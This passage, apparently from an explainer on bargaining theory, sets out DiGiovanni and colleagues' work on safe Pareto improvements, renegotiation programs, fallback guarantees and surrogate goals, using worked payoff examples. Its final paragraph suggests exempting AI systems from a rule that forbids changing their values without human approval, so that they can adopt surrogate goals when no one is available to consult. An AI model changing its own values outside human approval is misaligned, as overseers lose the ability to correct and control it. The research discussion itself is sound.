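DiGiovanni and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a player has no reason to respond differently to a program that treats him the same way. But a player's program can punish renegotiation even if he didn't intend it to. The yielding program in the example yields only to the exact code "always slot 1". Row's amended program has different code, so Column's program would respond with slot 2, and Row's expected payoff would fall to 0.2. Column would lose too, so he has good reason to write a program that yields to any program that would always play slot 1 against it. The theorem assumes that he has done so.

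### A payoff each player can secure

So far, both tables happened to name slot 3. If Row's table replaces a failure to meet with slot 1 and Column's replaces it with slot 2, the players still don't meet. This is the SPI selection problem again, and DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it.

Each player has a lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes of a game. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the minimum is 1 for each player. Slot 3 also pays each player 1.

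Each program names a set of acceptable replacements for the default outcome instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap improves on. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

Suppose the players would fail to meet under their defaults. Row's set contains every outcome that gives Column at most 1, including slot 1 and slot 3. Column's set contains every outcome that gives Row at most 1. The best outcome in both sets gives each player 1. If Column also accepts slot 1, the overlap includes it and Row gets 3. Row therefore gains a fallback without giving up the chance of his favourite slot.

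The players don't have to agree on a division, because each offers his opponent only what the opponent would get by giving in completely. Column gets 1 if he accepts slot 1 and no more than 1 if he refuses, so the offer gives him no incentive to refuse. If Row also offered to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player on average, Column would do better to rule out slot 1 and take the coin toss.

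### Amending any set

Players may start with quite different sets, so DiGiovanni and colleagues give a general rule for extending them. Row's program first computes the outcome the two programs would otherwise reach. It then adds outcomes that give Row at least the larger of his minimum and what he would otherwise get, and give Column exactly the larger of his minimum and what he would otherwise get. Column's program does the same with the roles reversed. If the players would otherwise fail to meet, Row adds outcomes that give him between 1 and 3 and Column exactly 1, and Column adds outcomes that give him between 1 and 3 and Row exactly 1. Both sets then contain the outcome worth 1 to each.

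Row's addition has to depend on Column's program. Suppose Row at first accepts only a lottery with an even chance of slot 1 or no meeting, worth 1.5 to him and 0.5 to Column. If Column accepts only slot 3, adding slot 3 raises Row's payoff from 0 to 1. But if Column also accepts the lottery, the selection rule might choose slot 3 and leave Row with 1 instead of 1.5. Row avoids this loss by adding slot 3 only when he and Column would otherwise fail to agree.

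With this rule, Row can't lose by extending his set. If Column accepts none of the new outcomes, nothing changes. If Column accepts some, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one they would have reached otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues require a selection rule under which such additions never lead to a worse result for either player, and they assume that Column's program doesn't respond by withdrawing outcomes from its own set. The same reasoning applies to Column, and once both players have extended their sets, each gets at least his minimum.

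The players need to use the same selection rule, much as players who compare code need to use the same programming language. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing the rule doesn't create a new conflict, because the players can produce the same result under any rule by narrowing their sets to a single outcome.

### What the minimum is worth

The guarantee's value depends on how much worse conflict is than each player's worst efficient outcome. When Row and Column could each demand 60 or 40, every efficient outcome gave each player at least 40, so the guarantee would give each of them 40 instead of the nothing they would get from a clash. If they can divide the 100 in any proportion, it is also efficient for one player to take everything, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. The guarantee then helps only if conflict is worse than getting nothing, for instance because fighting would also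 destroy 30 of what each player already owns.

The Pareto meet minimum can be worse than war. In the Demand Game, a country that disarms alone may get −5 while the other gets 5. That outcome is efficient because the armed country can't get more than 5 anywhere in the game. The minimum is therefore −5 for each country, below the −3 from war, although neither country would ever disarm alone. If both countries must keep their armies, only four cells of the game remain, and the minimum rises to 0.

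### Why nothing more is guaranteed

In the Scheduling Game, the players secure a total of 2 when 4 is possible. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2, but a sufficiently optimistic player will refuse it. Suppose Row is sure that Column would agree to the toss, but thinks there is a 60% chance that Column will accept slot 1 if Row offers nothing better. Row then expects an average of 2.2 from holding out, with a 60% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of the fallback of 1. If Column thinks the same about slot 2, both hold out and each gets 1.

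Renegotiating repeatedly doesn't remove the problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds and improve both payoffs in each one. A player who believes the other will have conceded almost everything by the last round may concede only a tiny amount each time. If both players believe this, they finish barely above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this can happen in any game where the players can't both get their best payoffs.

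Rabin had already shown that players who talk before a game get at least the minimum if they know each other's strategies, but talk alone doesn't guarantee this when their beliefs may be wrong. Renegotiation programs extend the guarantee to players with mistaken beliefs, but only if those beliefs satisfy the assumptions about punishment.

### A fallback that invites harder bargaining

One of those assumptions now looks doubtful. DiGiovanni reports an objection from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who pointed out that the extended programs offer their fallback to anyone who renegotiates at all. The other player therefore risks little by bargaining harder.

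For example, suppose Row is willing to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2. Column thinks there is a 60% chance that Row would also accept slot 2 if Column refused everything better for Row. Column's expected payoffs are then:

| | Row offers no fallback | Row offers the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Column accepts the coin toss** | 2 | 2 |
| **Column holds out for slot 2** | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Column now has a reason to submit a program that accepts the toss if Row has no fallback but holds out if he has one. If Row would not have accepted slot 2, his fallback reduces his payoff from 2 to 1.

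The theorem is still valid because it assumes that Column's program won't respond like this. But the example gives Column a reason to respond this way, which DiGiovanni and colleagues thought he would not have. To repair this, DiGiovanni proposes offering the fallback only if the other player bargains no harder than he would have without it. Column would then lose the fallback if he held out, and his expected payoff would be 1.8 again. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

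### What the other player would have done

To apply this condition, Row has to know how Column would have bargained if Row had offered no fallback. A program that can read Column's code may be able to work this out. Human negotiators can see what the other side demanded, but they can rarely verify what it would have demanded without the fallback.

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the problem. If a player gave an AI system a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, others would only need to check that the system's goal had changed. That would be simpler than checking its response to every possible program, but a delegate's preferences are also hard to verify, as the previous section explained.

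A conditional fallback also can't influence players who opt out of renegotiation, since they wouldn't receive it anyway, and these players might bargain harder against those who do renegotiate. DiGiovanni credits James Faville and Finnveden with one possible reason. A player who responds to every detail of the other's program may be easy to exploit, so he may prefer to base his demands on something cruder, such as whether the other player renegotiates at all.

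It wouldn't take many such players to make renegotiation unattractive. In the earlier example, Row raised his expected payoff from 1.8 to 2 by amending his program. But he loses 3 whenever a Column who would have yielded to "always slot 1" stands firm because he sees a renegotiation program. If more than one in nine of the Columns who would have yielded do this, Row is better off without the amendment.

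### Demands that rise when conflict becomes cheaper

An SPI improves on whatever demands the players bring to it, but players who expect a milder conflict may bring higher demands. Suppose Row and Column are dividing 100. A real conflict would leave each with −10, while renegotiation would replace it with a milder one worth 30 to each. Row is sure that Column would accept an even split, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that Column would give in to a demand for 60. Row's expected payoffs are:

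| | Column doesn't renegotiate | Column renegotiates |
|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 50** | 50 | 50 |
| **Row demands 60** | 39 | 51 |

Row therefore demands 60 if he expects Column to renegotiate. Column then gets 40 or 30, instead of the 50 he would have got if renegotiation had been impossible. Insurers face a similar problem, called moral hazard, when people take more risks because they are insured.

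Column may therefore refuse to take part unless he knows that his participation won't raise Row's demand. DiGiovanni makes this condition precise in two ways. Under *participation independence*, Row's demand is the same as it would have been if Column had not taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it is the same as it would have been if Row had known beforehand that Column would not take part.

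A player can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose Row expects Column to renegotiate and submits a program that demands 60 whether or not Column takes part. Taking part then doesn't weaken Column's position. But Row would have demanded only 50 if he had known that Column would opt out. If Column does opt out and refuses the 60, they end up in a real conflict that Row's expectation of renegotiation helped to cause.

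When players submit their programs independently, participation independence holds automatically, because Row can't adjust his choice to Column's and his renegotiation program makes the same demand as its default. DiGiovanni is less certain that players would insist on foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. That condition would at least ensure that adopting an SPI doesn't make conflict more likely with players who won't join.

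Foreknowledge independence may also be harder to achieve, because it covers decisions made long before the bargaining starts. DiGiovanni cites Oesterheld's worry about someone who plans to hand his resources over in 20 years to an AI system with a surrogate goal, and who makes many decisions differently until then because of that plan. An AI system that adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands has a stake in the threats they may provoke, but an owner who sets the demands beforehand knows that the threats will be aimed at something he doesn't care about.

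### When one player commits first

These results also assume that neither player can influence the other's choice of program. Suppose instead that Column reads Row's program before writing his own. If Row always chooses slot 1 and never renegotiates, Column's best reply is slot 1, and Row gets 3. If Row adds the fallback, Column gets 1 whether or not he accepts slot 1, so Row can no longer count on him to accept it. Row could restore Column's incentive to accept by making the fallback worth slightly less than 1 to him. But a player who is confident of committing first has little need for a fallback, and both players may be confident of this, as when letters cross.

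DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument survives when players don't commit simultaneously, but that this needs checking. In the conference version of the original paper, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) caution that if one player moves first, his decision whether to renegotiate may reveal private information to the other. For example, a country that offers to make any war less destructive may seem to expect to lose.

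Early commitments can also rule out renegotiation by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. The rule is meant to keep the system safe, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when it couldn't consult anyone. He suggests making an exception for that case.
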